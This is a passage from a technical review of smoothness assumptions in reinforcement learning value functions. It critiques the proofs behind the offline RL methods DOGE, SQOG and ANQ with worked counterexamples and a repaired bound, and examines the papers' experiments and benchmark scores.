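where W is the width of the range of values and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For the logistic map with σ = 0.01, this is about 161. At distance 0.001, the values can then differ by 0.16 instead of 1.96. The limit doubles when the noise halves, so a differentiable value function can still be very steep. The result also applies only to a system that really has the noise. Adding noise to a simulation gives smoother values, but they are the values of a different system.

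### Divergence along a trajectory

L is a worst case over all states and steps. A Lyapunov exponent λ instead measures the long-run rate at which runs starting near a particular point separate, with the gap growing roughly as e^(λt). *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) proves that if λ exceeds ln(1/γ), the value function is Hölder continuous at that point with exponent ln(1/γ)/λ. The proof assumes a deterministic policy and a gap that never exceeds a fixed multiple of e^(λt) times the initial distance. If λ is below ln(1/γ), the function is Lipschitz there.

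For the logistic map, λ is ln 4 for the starting point 0 and ln 2 for almost every other starting point. With a discount factor of 0.8, the exponent is therefore 0.161 at 0 and 0.322 at almost every other point.

Wang and colleagues give an example showing that the exponent cannot be improved in general. The action sets the next state directly, within the range −1 to 1, and the penalty at each step is the state's distance from 0. The policy doubles the state at each step, up to the limits of the range, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the state starts at 0, it stays there and the total discounted penalty is 0. If it starts at 0.001, it reaches 1 after ten steps and stays there, and the total is 3.93.

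The optimal policy in the same environment moves to 0 immediately, so the optimal Q function is |s| + 0.9 · |a|, which is very smooth. A smooth environment therefore does not guarantee smooth values for every policy, and a training algorithm may have to evaluate many bad policies before it finds a good one.

Small changes to the policy can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues prove that the value from a fixed starting state is also Hölder continuous in the policy's parameters, with the same exponent. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, argue that this makes it hard for a value network to stay accurate as the policy changes. They describe positive Lyapunov exponents as typical of many continuous-control environments. The Lipschitz guarantee is lost only when the Lyapunov exponent exceeds a threshold, but at a discount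 factor of 0.99 that threshold is only 0.01, or 1% growth per step.

### Jumps in a calm river

The results so far assume a continuous reward. Many tasks instead give an all-or-nothing reward for reaching a goal. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the true Q function can then be discontinuous even if the dynamics are as smooth as possible.

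Their example is a continuous version of riverswim, a standard test of exploration. A swimmer starts at position 0 and chooses a stroke at each step, while a current pushes left. Reaching −1 earns a small reward and reaching 1 earns a large one. The run ends at either position. Two swimmers who make the same stroke stay the same distance apart, so L_P is 1.

Suppose the strongest stroke is 0.15, the current is 0.05, the large reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The swimmer can gain at most 0.1 per step. From 0.900, one stroke reaches the goal, so the position has value 1. From 0.899, it takes two strokes, so the position has value 0.9. The value jumps again wherever the number of strokes rises by one, although the jumps get smaller farther from the goal. The Q function also jumps as the action changes, since at 0.900 a slightly weaker stroke falls short.

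Gottesman and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 3% of the strongest stroke, which turned the jumps into steep slopes. With the numbers above, the slope near the last jump would be about 9, while the average slope over several strokes is about 1.

They then ran an exploration algorithm that uses an assumed Lipschitz constant to estimate how good unvisited regions could be. The true constant is infinite, but the algorithm earned the most reward over 50 episodes with an assumed constant of about 1, close to the average slope. Larger constants made it explore too much, and smaller ones too little.

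### Ignoring changes at short range

Gottesman and colleagues describe this broader slope with a coarse-grained constant L_α, the largest ratio of value change to distance among pairs of points at least α apart. For any bounded function, L_α is finite for every positive α, even if the function jumps. In the river, L_α for state values is about 1.9 when α is 0.1, the progress made in one stroke, because two positions just over 0.1 apart can have two jumps between them. When α is 0.5, L_α is about 0.94.

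At distances d above α, the values differ by at most L_α · d. For closer pairs, the definition gives no direct limit, so the proof goes through a third point that is at least α from both. This gives

L_α · (d + 2α)

which does not approach 0 as the inputs get closer. With α = 0.1, the limit in the river is still 0.38 at a distance of almost 0, although the largest jump is only 0.1. Smaller values of α help somewhat: with α = 0.01, the constant is 10 and the limit is 0.2. Coarse-grained smoothness therefore suits inputs at moderate distances from the data, where a Lipschitz bound may be infinite, but it can't show that the error vanishes near a training point.

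Gottesman and colleagues say that sampling a function at a spacing of about α gives an upper bound on L_α, but that no sample can give one for an ordinary Lipschitz constant. The first claim requires an assumption that rules out narrow spikes between the samples. When α is 0.1, a spike of height 1 at a single point raises L_α to at least 10, and a sample would almost certainly miss it.

Some environments guarantee that true values change slowly. Suppose that from any state, the program can reach any other state within a given distance in at most k steps, and that no reward is negative. It can then walk from the worse of two nearby states to the better one and continue from there, so the worse state's value is at least γ^k times the better one's. The two values therefore differ by at most (1 − γ^k) times the larger value. In the river, k is 1 for states within 0.1 of each other, so the limit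 on the difference is 0.1, exactly the size of the last jump. Gottesman and colleagues use this limit to derive a bound of 2 on L_α, close to the true 1.9.

They state the limit for Q values with any two first actions, but the argument works only for state values, where the program can start walking immediately. At 0.900, the strongest stroke has a Q value of 1. Drifting back to 0.850 and then swimming to the goal has a Q value of 0.81, so the two differ by 0.19, not 0.1. An argument about an out-of-distribution action also has to allow for the value lost by taking that action.

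### Which distance

Reachability depends on how we measure distance. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of two points on opposite sides of a maze wall. Suppose the points are 2 centimetres apart, and the goal is one step from the first and 50 steps from the second. At a discount factor of 0.9, their values are 1 and about 0.006, so the true value function's Lipschitz constant is at least about 50 per metre, and it would be larger if the wall were thinner.

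Measured along the shortest route, the points are far apart and the difference in value is unsurprising. But a network that receives ordinary coordinates is smooth in straight-line distance. If its constant is 10 per metre, its outputs at the two points differ by at most 0.2, so at least one of them is wrong by at least about 0.4. The three-term error bound still holds if we use straight-line distance for the learned function and route length for the true one, but then both distances have to be small. Calculating route length also requires knowing where the walls are, and an offline dataset may not include that information.

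The 0-1 metric, under which any two different inputs are 1 apart, is the other extreme. Le Lan and colleagues prove that every bounded function is Lipschitz under this metric. Harder and Peitz note that L = 1 is always valid, since two runs can never be more than 1 apart. The classical condition therefore holds at every discount factor. For rewards between −1 and 1, L_R is 2, and the formula gives 2/(1 − γ), the uninformative constant in *Partial Action Replacement*.

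That paper also assumes that the learned Q function has this constant, and suggests controlling the network's spectral norms or gradients to encourage it. Those methods limit how quickly the output changes with Euclidean distance. Under the 0-1 metric, clipping the outputs to the range of possible values is enough to guarantee the constant, even if the network has a spike next to every data point.

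Le Lan and colleagues also study distances based on behaviour. A bisimulation metric treats two states as close if every action gives them similar rewards and leads to next states that are themselves close. Under this metric, the optimal Q function has constant 1 by construction. Computing the metric requires the rewards and transition probabilities, and the running time grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of states. A simpler distance is the largest difference between the optimal Q values of two states over all actions, which also gives constant 1.

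They compared six such distances on 100 randomly generated environments with 200 states and 5 actions each. They took the optimal Q values of some states as known and gave each remaining state the values of its nearest known state. Distances under which the optimal Q function is continuous generally gave better estimates, except for an all-or-nothing version of bisimulation that treated most states as unrelated. The distance based on optimal Q values did best, but calculating it requires the values being estimated.

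## Proofs in offline reinforcement learning that argue from distance to value

An offline algorithm needs a rule for which unrecorded actions a policy may take. If it allows none, the policy can't improve much on the one that collected the data, but if it allows all of them, the policy drifts towards actions whose values the network overestimates. Several methods therefore allow unrecorded actions only near the data, and support this choice with theorems about distance. Three of these methods rely on the same inequality, which applies the square-root bound for infinitely wide networks to a learned Q function.

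### The theorem behind DOGE

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, propose an algorithm called DOGE. It lets a policy choose unrecorded actions as long as a learned measure of their distance from the data stays, on average, below a threshold. Their Theorem 1 is the theoretical case for doing so. Let x be a state-action pair outside the dataset, n the nearest pair in it and d the distance between them. Then

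|Q̂(x) − Q̂(n)| ≤ C · [√(min(‖x‖, ‖n‖) · d) + 2d]

The theorem also bounds d for pairs inside the convex hull of the dataset, which is the set of all weighted averages of data points. There, d is at most B, the largest distance between any two data points. Li and colleagues conclude that the estimates inside the hull, and just outside it, "cannot be too far off".

The proof assumes an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, trained with infinitesimal steps. The difference between two estimates is then the dot product of the feature difference Φ(x) − Φ(n) with β, the shortest weight change that fits the bootstrapped targets. Bietti and Mairal's bound limits the length of Φ(x) − Φ(n), so a limit on the length of β is enough to bound the difference between the estimates.

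### A mismatched pair of norms

For that limit, Li and colleagues use the infinity norm of β, the size of its largest entry. They multiply it by the Euclidean length of Φ(x) − Φ(n) and treat the product as an upper bound on the dot product. This step is wrong. If both vectors consist of 100 ones, the infinity norm of β is 1 and the Euclidean length of Φ(x) − Φ(n) is 10, so the supposed bound is 10, but the dot product is 100. With a million ones, the supposed bound is 1,000 and the dot product is a million. The gap grows with the number of features, and the theorem is about a network with infinitely many.

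The step also fails for the kernel itself. With a single training input of length 1 and a label of 1, the output falls from 1 at that input to 0 at the opposite input, a distance of 2 away. For this pair, the square bracket in the theorem is √2 + 4, or about 5.4. In a network with 10,000 hidden units, the largest entry of β is about 0.03, so the theorem would limit the change in output to about 0.16, but the actual change is 1. The largest entry shrinks towards 0 as units are added, so at infinite width the inequality would hold only if every learned Q function were constant.

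Defining C as the Euclidean length of β fixes the error, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds a dot product by the product of two Euclidean lengths. This length is the RKHS norm, √(YᵀK⁻¹Y). In the example it is 0.71, which gives a valid bound of 3.8. The theorem keeps its form, but C calculated from the published definition would be far too small.

### A constant of unknown size

Li and colleagues describe C as finite but don't estimate it. For a single fit to a finite dataset, the repaired C is finite if the kernel matrix is invertible. But they define C as the supremum of the norm over all fits during training, and the targets change from one fit to the next. If all the targets grow tenfold, so does C. Calling C finite therefore assumes that the targets stay bounded, and unbounded growth is one of the failures that offline methods are designed to prevent.

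A single target is enough to show that C can't be very small. The feature vector of an input x has length √2 · ‖x‖, so fitting a target of 300 at an input of length 5 requires a norm of at least 300/(5√2), or about 42, and fitting other data as well can only raise this minimum. At a distance of 0.1 from that input, the bound then allows the estimate to change by at least 38, which is 13% of the target. To reduce this to 1%, the distance has to be below 0.001.

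### Inside and outside the convex hull

Apart from the cap on d, DOGE's inequality is the same inside and outside the hull, even though the paper's main idea is that networks interpolate well inside it but extrapolate poorly outside it. Suppose the data lie at positions 0 and 10 on a line. Position 5 is inside the hull and 5 away from the data, so the bound on the difference between its estimate and its neighbour's is at least 10C. Position 10.1 is outside the hull but only 0.1 away from the data, and its bound is 1.2C.

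The cap adds very little. If R is the largest input length, then C · [√(RB) + 2B] is a cap for the whole hull. Any two training points are at most B apart, so the same expression also limits the difference between their values, and it must be at least as large as the full range of values in the dataset. If the learned values there run from 0 to 100, the cap is at least 100, and an interior estimate can differ from its nearest neighbour's by that much without exceeding it.

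Dense data would make the bound useful, but the hull depends only on the outermost points, so it doesn't measure density. Deleting every interior point leaves the hull and B unchanged while the gaps in the data grow.

In high dimensions, the gaps are large even in the middle of a big dataset. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that researchers often use to test offline methods, has 17 state coordinates and 6 action coordinates. Suppose a dataset contained a million state-action pairs drawn from a standard normal distribution in 23 dimensions. The data would be densest at the centre, deep inside the hull, but the pair nearest the centre would typically be about 1.8 away. In two dimensions, it would be about 0.001 away.

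Real robot data are more favourable than this because joint angles and velocities depend on one another, so the data lie close to a lower-dimensional surface. Distances along that surface can be much shorter. But if the surface is curved, the convex hull of the data describes it poorly. On a sphere, every new point is outside the hull of the existing points, however close it is to them, and most of the hull is not on the sphere.

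DOGE's algorithm replaces the nearest-point distance, which would be slow to compute for a large dataset, with the output of a trained network. For a given state, the network's ideal output is the average distance from an action to all the recorded actions. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle, and half the drivers in the log steered left (−1) while the other half steered right (+1). The average distance is (0 + 2)/2 = 1 for steering left and (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for driving straight on (0). DOGE's default threshold is the average of this measure over the data, which is also 1 here, so the policy may drive into the obstacle. The nearest-point distance, however, is 0 for either recorded action and 1 for driving straight on.

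The same example shows why the theorem doesn't support the accuracy claim. If both recorded actions have a true value of 10 and the collision has a true value of −100, a network that outputs 10 for all three actions satisfies the inequality because its estimates are equal. But its estimate for the collision, which is inside the hull, is wrong by 110. Both terms on the left of the inequality are network outputs, so the proof doesn't involve the true Q function.

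### DOGE's performance bound

Li and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse the final policy can be than the best one. It depends on how many times larger the squared Bellman error can be on the state-action pairs the policy visits than on the data. They bound this ratio by a fraction. The numerator is the square of a sum of terms that include the maximum reward and the distances from the dataset's average point, and the denominator is a lower limit on the squared Bellman error on the data. A better fit to the data therefore loosens the bound on the ratio. If the lower limit falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the bound becomes 100 times as large.

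The performance bound multiplies the square root of the ratio by the training error, so if the two errors shrink together, the improvement cancels out. If the estimated value at the average point isn't negative, what remains at a discount factor of 0.99 is at least 19,800 times the maximum reward. The values of two policies can differ by at most 200 times the maximum reward, so the bound is uninformative in this case.

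The use of the average point is also questionable. In the driving example, the average of the recorded actions is the collision.

### Continuity of the wrong function

Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, extend DOGE's theorem to a margin around the hull. They set the width of the margin, r, to the largest distance between any point of the hull and its nearest data point. They state that every point in the margin is within r of the data, but the correct limit is 2r, because the margin starts at the edge of the hull, where there may be no data. For example, with data at the corners of a square of side 2, r is 1.41, and a point 1.41 straight out from the middle of a side is 1.73 from the nearest corner. The correction changes only the constants.

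Yao and colleagues' algorithm, SQOG, trains the network to give an unrecorded action about the same value as a recorded neighbour, which makes the estimates more stable. To argue that this also makes them more accurate, they prove in Proposition 3 that if the estimate for every recorded action is within ε/2 of its true value, then a recorded action's estimate is within ε of the true value of any unrecorded action close enough to it.

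This requires the true value to change by less than ε/2 between the two actions. They justify this with their Proposition 2, which shows that the learned Q function is uniformly continuous, meaning that for any tolerance, a single distance between inputs keeps the change in output within that tolerance throughout the region. This does not limit how much the true value can change. In the river example from Gottesman and colleagues, the true value of a stroke at position 0.900 jumps from 0.9 to 1 when the stroke becomes just strong enough to reach the goal. When ε is 0.2 or less, no positive distance guarantees the conclusion across that jump.

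Proposition 3 becomes correct if we assume that the true Q function is continuous too. To apply it, we also need to know how small the distance must be. If the true function has Lipschitz constant L, any distance below ε/(2L) works, which is 0.05 for ε = 0.2 and L = 2. In their experiments, Yao and colleagues create unrecorded actions by adding noise of up to 0.5 in either direction to recorded ones. At a distance of 0.5, a true function with constant 2 can change by 1, ten times what the proposition allows.

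A later theorem in the same paper assumes the conclusion of Proposition 3 and shows that SQOG's updates then move a bad estimate towards the truth. The reasoning is sound if that assumption holds. Suppose the recorded neighbour has an estimate of 10 and the true value of the unrecorded action is between 9 and 11. If the network currently outputs 5 for that action, a small step towards 10 must reduce the error. If it outputs 9.5 and the true value is 9.1, the step increases the error, but the error stays below 2. The assumption fails for the collision in the driving example, where the step moves the estimate towards 10 although the true value is −100.

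Another of their proofs bounds the difference between the average estimates under the learned policy and the policy that collected the data. It uses the distance between the two policies' average actions, which doesn't work for a nonlinear function. Suppose the data-collecting policy takes the actions −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and the learned policy takes them with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. Both average actions are 0, so the bound is 0. But if the network estimates the value of each action as its absolute value, the average estimates are 0.5 for the data-collecting policy and 0.4 for the learned policy.

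Replacing d with the Wasserstein distance between the two action distributions fixes this step, and the square-root bound then holds. The Wasserstein distance is 0.1 here, because turning one distribution into the other means moving 10% of the probability by a distance of 1.

### How many actions a neighbourhood needs

*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents ANQ, an algorithm that does not use the hull. ANQ is designed to bootstrap only from actions within a radius ρ of an action recorded for the same state. In the driving example with ρ = 0.2, this rules out driving straight on. ANQ searches within a smaller radius around recorded actions that seem better than average for their state, and a larger one around those that seem worse.

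To limit how much estimates can change within the radius, Mao and colleagues take the inequality directly from DOGE, so it needs the same repair to its constant. Their new theorem is about coverage. It gives a number of recorded actions that is enough for the neighbourhoods to include every action that the data-collecting policy might take in a given state. If n actions are drawn independently in that state, coverage holds with probability at least 1 − δ when

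n ≥ [log N + log(1/δ)] / [C₀ · (ρ/2)^p]

Here p is the number of action coordinates, and N is the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover the set of possible actions. The constant C₀ ensures that the policy isn't too unlikely to act in any part of that set. The proof shows that, with enough samples, each of the N balls probably contains at least one recorded action. Any two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart, so every possible action is then within ρ of a recorded one.

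Halving ρ multiplies the factor 1/(ρ/2)^p by 2^p, which is 2 for one coordinate, 8 for three and 64 for six. Halving ρ also increases the logarithm of N. The table gives the approximate requirement for 95% confidence when the actions are spread evenly between −1 and 1 in every coordinate.

| Action coordinates | Actions needed for ρ = 0.2 | Actions needed for ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 240 |
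| 3 | 180,000 | 1.7 million |
| 6 | 18 billion | 1.3 trillion |

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and a policy that uses only a small part of the action space needs far fewer. For evenly spread actions, though, the requirement is still large. With six coordinates and ρ = 0.2, dividing the volume of the action space by that of one neighbourhood shows that at least 190,000 actions are needed, even if they are placed perfectly.

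These actions must all come from the same state. When states are continuous, a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a dataset usually holds one action per state. The permitted set is then a single ball around that action, and the theorem applies only if the policy's actions in that state barely vary.

To pool actions from neighbouring states, we would have to assume that the data-collecting policy and the true values change slowly from state to state, and we would need neighbouring states that are close enough. ANQ does pool information in practice, because the network it trains to estimate state values generalises between states. The coverage theorem doesn't justify this, because it holds the state fixed.

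Mao and colleagues also compare a policy that stays within the neighbourhoods with one that uses only recorded actions. They limit the difference between the states that the two policies visit by

γ · K · ρ / (2(1 − γ))

on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. With γ = 0.99 and K = 1, the limit is 0.5 for a radius of 0.01 and almost 1 for a radius of 0.02, so larger radii give no useful guarantee.

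The constant K limits how much the probabilities of the next states change with the action. They argue that K is small in physical systems because a small change in the action usually leads to a small change in the next state. But that argument is about the distance between next states, while K depends on how much their distributions overlap. In a deterministic environment, if two actions lead to next states a millimetre apart, the distributions don't overlap. K is then infinite whenever different actions lead to different states. The Wasserstein distance would reflect that the states are close, but the proof would have to change to use it.

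### Stating both smoothness assumptions

Wanjari assumes that the learned and true Q functions have Lipschitz constants L̂ and L, respectively, and that the learned function's error is at most ε at every recorded pair. He subtracts a penalty of λd from the learned value and aims to prove that the result never exceeds the true value. Such a guarantee would prevent overestimates from leading a policy to choose a bad action.

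The three-term error bound limits the overestimate to (L̂ + L)d + ε, so the penalty must be at least that large. Dividing by d gives λ ≥ L̂ + L + ε/d. To get a single λ for all pairs, the theorem replaces d with d_min, the smallest distance from the pair in question to any pair outside the dataset.

In a continuous space, d_min is always 0, because a pair outside the dataset is at distance 0 from itself, and a pair in the dataset has unrecorded pairs arbitrarily close to it. The definition may have been meant as the smallest distance between the dataset and any unrecorded pair, but that is also 0. No finite λ satisfies the condition unless ε is 0.

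If L̂ = 10, L = 5 and ε = 0.2, a λ of 17 is enough for pairs at least 0.1 from the data, but pairs at a distance of 0.01 need 35 and pairs at 0.001 need 215. At a recorded pair the penalty is 0 for any λ, so an overestimate of 0.2 remains.

Subtracting (L̂ + L)d + ε instead gives a valid lower bound everywhere. With the same constants, this lowers the estimate by 0.2 at a recorded pair and by 1.7 at a distance of 0.1. If the estimate at that distance was already 1.7 too low, it ends up 3.4 below the true value.

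The lower bound in Wanjari's theorem doesn't apply to his algorithm, because the two use different penalties. The theorem's penalty is 0 at recorded pairs and grows with distance from them. The algorithm instead lowers the rewards of recorded pairs before training, wherever a pair's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours is large. The 30% of pairs with the closest neighbours receive no penalty. An unrecorded action never receives a penalty of its own, so its estimate falls only if the network generalises from penalised pairs nearby. The algorithm may still be a reasonable way to discourage policies from entering regions with sparse data.

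Debes and Tuytelaars assume that the critic is Lipschitz, and so does *Beyond Penalization*. The algorithm in *Beyond Penalization* estimates how familiar an action is by adding noise to it and measuring how well a model trained on the data can restore it. If an unfamiliar action seems likely to lead to an unfamiliar or worse state, the algorithm trains the critic's estimate for that action towards the lowest possible value, which is −100 if rewards are at least −1 and the discount factor is 0.99. This target can't be an overestimate, and proving this requires no smoothness assumption.

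Unfamiliar actions that seem promising instead get a target based on the best recorded action plus a bonus, which can be too high. One theorem in *Beyond Penalization* bounds the error in the learned values, and this bound includes the bonus even when the dynamics model and the detector of unfamiliar actions are perfect. The bound on the policy's performance omits the bonus and multiplies the errors of the model and the detector by constants of unknown size.

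### The case for the kernel theorems

Li and colleagues acknowledge gaps between the kernel assumption and real training. They defend the assumption as common in research on generalisation and among the most advanced tools available, and leave a more accurate analysis to future work. Mao and colleagues note that the theory doesn't apply to some advanced architectures. It also doesn't strictly apply to their own critic, which has two hidden layers of 256 units, because the theorem assumes one hidden layer of infinite width.

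This defence is reasonable if the theorems only motivate the algorithms. Staying near the data can be a good rule even if its proof has a gap, and experiments can test the rule directly. Li and colleagues also measured learned values on simulated robots and found that the largest differences in value between a point and its nearest data point grew with the distance between them, which supports the stability claim. The defence is weaker when a paper presents the theorem as a safety guarantee, as Yao and colleagues do, because the guarantee depends on the theorem's premises being true.

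### A repaired theorem

A sound argument from distance to accuracy is possible, and it doesn't need infinite width. It also doesn't have to assume that the estimates at the recorded pairs are accurate, because that follows from the other premises. For a fixed deterministic policy, the premises are:

- The environment is deterministic, or the targets average over enough outcomes to remove the effect of chance.
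- At every recorded pair, the Bellman error is at most f, measured against the network's current estimates.
- From every recorded next state, the policy's action gives a pair within distance d of some recorded pair.
- The learned Q function has Lipschitz constant L̂ in a region that contains all these pairs and the pair x in question.
- The policy's true Q function has Lipschitz constant L in the same region.

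Let e be the largest error at any recorded pair. At a pair within d of the data, the error is then at most e + (L̂ + L)d. Each target contains γ times the estimate at such a pair, so e is at most f + γ · [e + (L̂ + L)d]. Solving for e gives, for every pair x in the region within d of the data,

|Q̂(x) − Q(x)| ≤ [f + (L̂ + L)d] / (1 − γ)

In the two-state example from Fujimoto and colleagues, the Bellman error is 0 but the estimates are off by 90 and 100. The example violates the premise about next states because the log contains no action from the second state, so the data do not constrain the estimate there.

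Dividing by 1 − γ makes the bound large unless d and f are very small. A five-layer network with each layer's norm capped at 2 has L̂ of at most 32. If L is 10, d is 0.01 and f is 0.01, the error is at most 4.3 for γ = 0.9 and 43 for γ = 0.99. With rewards between 0 and 1, true values can range up to 10 and 100 respectively, so the bound is 43% of the range in both cases. Guessing the middle of the range would give an error of at most 50% of the range. For the bound to be 1% of the range, d would have to be at most 0.00024, even with no Bellman error.

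We could instead use the repaired version of DOGE's inequality, which replaces L̂d with the square-root expression. This also assumes that the network has one hidden layer, that we know its RKHS norm and the largest input length, and that its outputs are close to those of the infinite-width limit. If the outputs match that limit exactly, the norm is 9.9, and the inputs have length 1, then the bound falls to 1% of the range only at a distance of about one millionth.

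For a given policy and dataset, we can calculate the distances and the Bellman errors, and use the network's weights to compute an upper bound on L̂. The true function's constant has to come from knowledge of the environment.

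## Experiments on value estimates away from the data

Researchers can test the accuracy claim directly in a simulator. They put a simulated robot in a chosen state, take a chosen action, follow the policy from there and add up the discounted rewards. The average over many runs approximates the true Q value, which they can compare with the network's estimate. The papers on DOGE and SQOG both include experiments of this kind, but they plot adjusted values or errors. Other experiments compare the network's outputs with one another, which tests only stability, or score the final policy, which tests neither accuracy nor stability directly.

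### Estimates against true values

Li and colleagues used a random walk on a line from −10 to 10. Each action is a step of up to 1 in either direction, and the reward rises from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right end. They trained critics with a discount factor of 0.9 on several datasets of 200 steps, each with a different shape. The critics' errors tended to be low inside the convex hull of the data and near its edge across different random seeds.

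The errors in their plots are relative. For each position, Li and colleagues subtract the true value from the estimate for every action, then subtract the lowest of these differences from all of them. They did this because values, and therefore errors, are larger near the goal. Adding 50 to every estimate would therefore leave the plots unchanged. An underestimate for one action can also appear as an error for another. If the estimate for a recorded action is exactly right and the estimate for an unrecorded one is 3 too low, the plotted error is 3 for the recorded action and 0 for the unrecorded one.

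Relative error is still informative about the choice between actions in a state, because that choice depends only on the differences between their estimates. But bootstrapping uses the whole estimate, so an error shared by all the actions in a state spreads to the states before it. The experiment is therefore only a partial test of accuracy. The environment is also easy, because it has nothing like the edge of a table, where a small change in action can change the value sharply. If the policy always steps right, changing the first step by 1 changes the true value by at most 1, on a scale that runs up to 10.

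Yao and colleagues tested SQOG on a simulated cart that balances a jointed pole. They collected a million samples from a trained policy and picked the two most common states. In each state, they evaluated the critic for actions from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and estimated the true values by averaging 1,000 simulated runs. They compared SQOG with TD3+BC, a standard method that trains a policy to choose highly valued actions while imitating the recorded ones. The best actions lay in a gap between recorded actions in one state and just outside the recorded range in the other. TD3+BC misjudged the values there, while SQOG's estimates followed the true values over most of the range from −1 to 1.

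This is the more direct test of accuracy at unrecorded actions, but it covers only two states, both common in the data. Yao and colleagues also multiplied the values by a constant to fit them between 0 and 1. If each curve has its own constant, estimates of 50, 40 and 30 would match true values of 100, 80 and 60 perfectly after scaling. Interpolation makes the curves look smooth, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the true function could be irregular or have steps.

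They also tracked the difference between normalised estimates and normalised true values on three datasets from simulated walking robots. The difference shrank over a million training steps, which supports the estimates' overall accuracy. However, they did not sort the errors by distance from the data, so the result can't show whether being closer to the data made the estimates more accurate.

### Estimates against one another

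Li and colleagues measured value estimates on three simulated robots without using true values. They created new state-action pairs inside the convex hull by taking weighted averages of recorded pairs, and pairs outside it by making some weights negative and letting the weights sum to something other than 1. For each new pair, they found the nearest recorded pair and plotted the difference between the two pairs' value estimates against the distance between them. The largest differences grew with distance and were smaller for pairs inside the hull than for most pairs outside it.

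These results are evidence only about stability. They are weak support for the theorem itself, because a linear function would also show larger differences at larger distances. Testing the square root would require measuring how the differences shrink at very short distances.

The sampled pairs also differ from the ones that matter in training, because DOGE bootstraps from states in the dataset and changes only the action, whereas these averages change both the state and the action. The average of two robot poses may be a pose that the robot never takes. Simulating the policy from the new pairs, where the simulator permits it, would have let the experiment test whether the value estimates were accurate.

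### Task scores

The main results in all three papers are scores on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert one. The locomotion datasets come from three simulated robots and range from random movement to a mixture of mediocre and expert behaviour. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze and gets a reward only at the goal.

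The table adds up the scores on the same twelve locomotion datasets and six AntMaze datasets. The scores for DOGE, CQL, IQL and TD3+BC come from Li and colleagues. CQL lowers the estimates for unrecorded actions, and IQL bootstraps only from recorded actions.

| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| ANQ | 875.4 ± 28.0 | 441.6 ± 21.7 |
| SQOG | 848.0 ± 24.4 | not reported |
| DOGE | 768.6 ± 55.4 | 403.3 ± 40.9 |
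| CQL | 726.1 ± 31.7 | 297.7 ± 49.0 |
| IQL | 717.4 ± 55.9 | 389.0 ± 26.5 |
| TD3+BC | 698.5 ± 49.0 | 145.9 ± 21.9 |

The spreads are sums of the standard deviations on the individual datasets, which overstates how much a total varies if the runs are independent. If the five runs per method are independent, DOGE's 42.5-point lead over CQL on locomotion has a standard error of about 12 points and is probably real. On the same assumption, its 14.3-point lead over IQL on AntMaze could easily be chance, because the standard error is about 10 points.

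But 40.1 of those 42.5 points come from a single dataset, medium-quality data from a one-legged hopping robot. DOGE beats CQL on six of the twelve datasets and loses on the other six.

Differences between implementations can be larger than either lead. Mao and colleagues report an AntMaze total of 218.0 for CQL on the same six datasets, 80 points below the figure in the table. In their comparison, ANQ leads the next-best method, IQL, by 49 points.

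### Data with holes

Li and colleagues also removed about a tenth of the data from four of the AntMaze datasets, all of it from two small areas on the only route to the goal. DOGE's total score fell from 242.8 to 110.4, IQL's from 234.1 to 24.0 and CQL's from 169.6 to 19.2. DOGE kept much more of its performance, but its runs varied widely. On one dataset it averaged 40.2 with a standard deviation of 32.9.

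To succeed, the robot has to cross a hole in the data, an area with no recorded states. DOGE's distance constraint applies only to actions at recorded states, so it doesn't apply inside the hole. The policy network has to generalise there, perhaps just by continuing in the same direction. The critic probably had to generalise as well, since few or no recorded transitions connect the near side of the hole to the goal. A successful crossing is therefore indirect evidence that the critic's estimates are useful, but it doesn't show how large their errors are.

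Mao and colleagues discarded transitions from the AntMaze data at random, which widens the gaps between data points everywhere instead of emptying one region. ANQ beat IQL and another method at almost every level of thinning, and its lead grew as the data became scarcer. They also mixed expert and random locomotion data, and ANQ again generally did best, especially when little of the data came from experts. Both experiments test robustness, and like the earlier ones they measure only scores.

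### Why a good score does not confirm the theorem

A policy can get a high score with inaccurate estimates. If every estimate is 50 too high, the same action still has the highest estimate in every state. A policy can also fail when its estimates are fairly accurate. If two actions are worth 10 and 9.9, errors of 0.1 in opposite directions are enough to reverse their order, and repeated wrong choices can take a robot into states from which it can't recover.

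Each method also changes several things at once. DOGE's distance constraint pulls the policy towards recorded behaviour, which would help even if the learned function were discontinuous, as long as the recorded actions are reasonable. Li and colleagues tuned the strength of the constraint separately for groups of datasets, and changed the discount factor and the critic's learning rate for AntMaze. DOGE, SQOG and ANQ are all based on the same inequality, so the inequality cannot explain why their locomotion totals differ by up to 107 points.

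Li and colleagues ran a more informative test by varying DOGE's threshold, which sets the permitted distance from the data. On the medium hopping data, the score was 44.6 with a strict threshold, 98.6 with the default and 32.9 with the loosest, where results also varied enormously between runs. The drop at the loosest threshold is what we would expect if estimates far from the data are unreliable. Distance matters less in some other environments. On the medium data from HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, loosening the threshold from the default to the maximum changed the score only from 45.3 to 46.1.

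One comparison in the SQOG paper goes against a simple reading of the theory. Yao and colleagues created SQOG's unrecorded actions with two kinds of noise, both limited to 0.5 in either direction. SQOG scored an average of 79.7 over six datasets with normal noise cut off at the limits, and 49.9 with uniform noise. The average shift per coordinate is about 0.34 for the normal noise and 0.25 for the uniform noise, so the actions closer to the data on average gave the worse result. Yao and colleagues suggest that uniform noise spreads the samples too thinly over the important regions. The inequality depends only on distance and input length, so it can't explain the difference.

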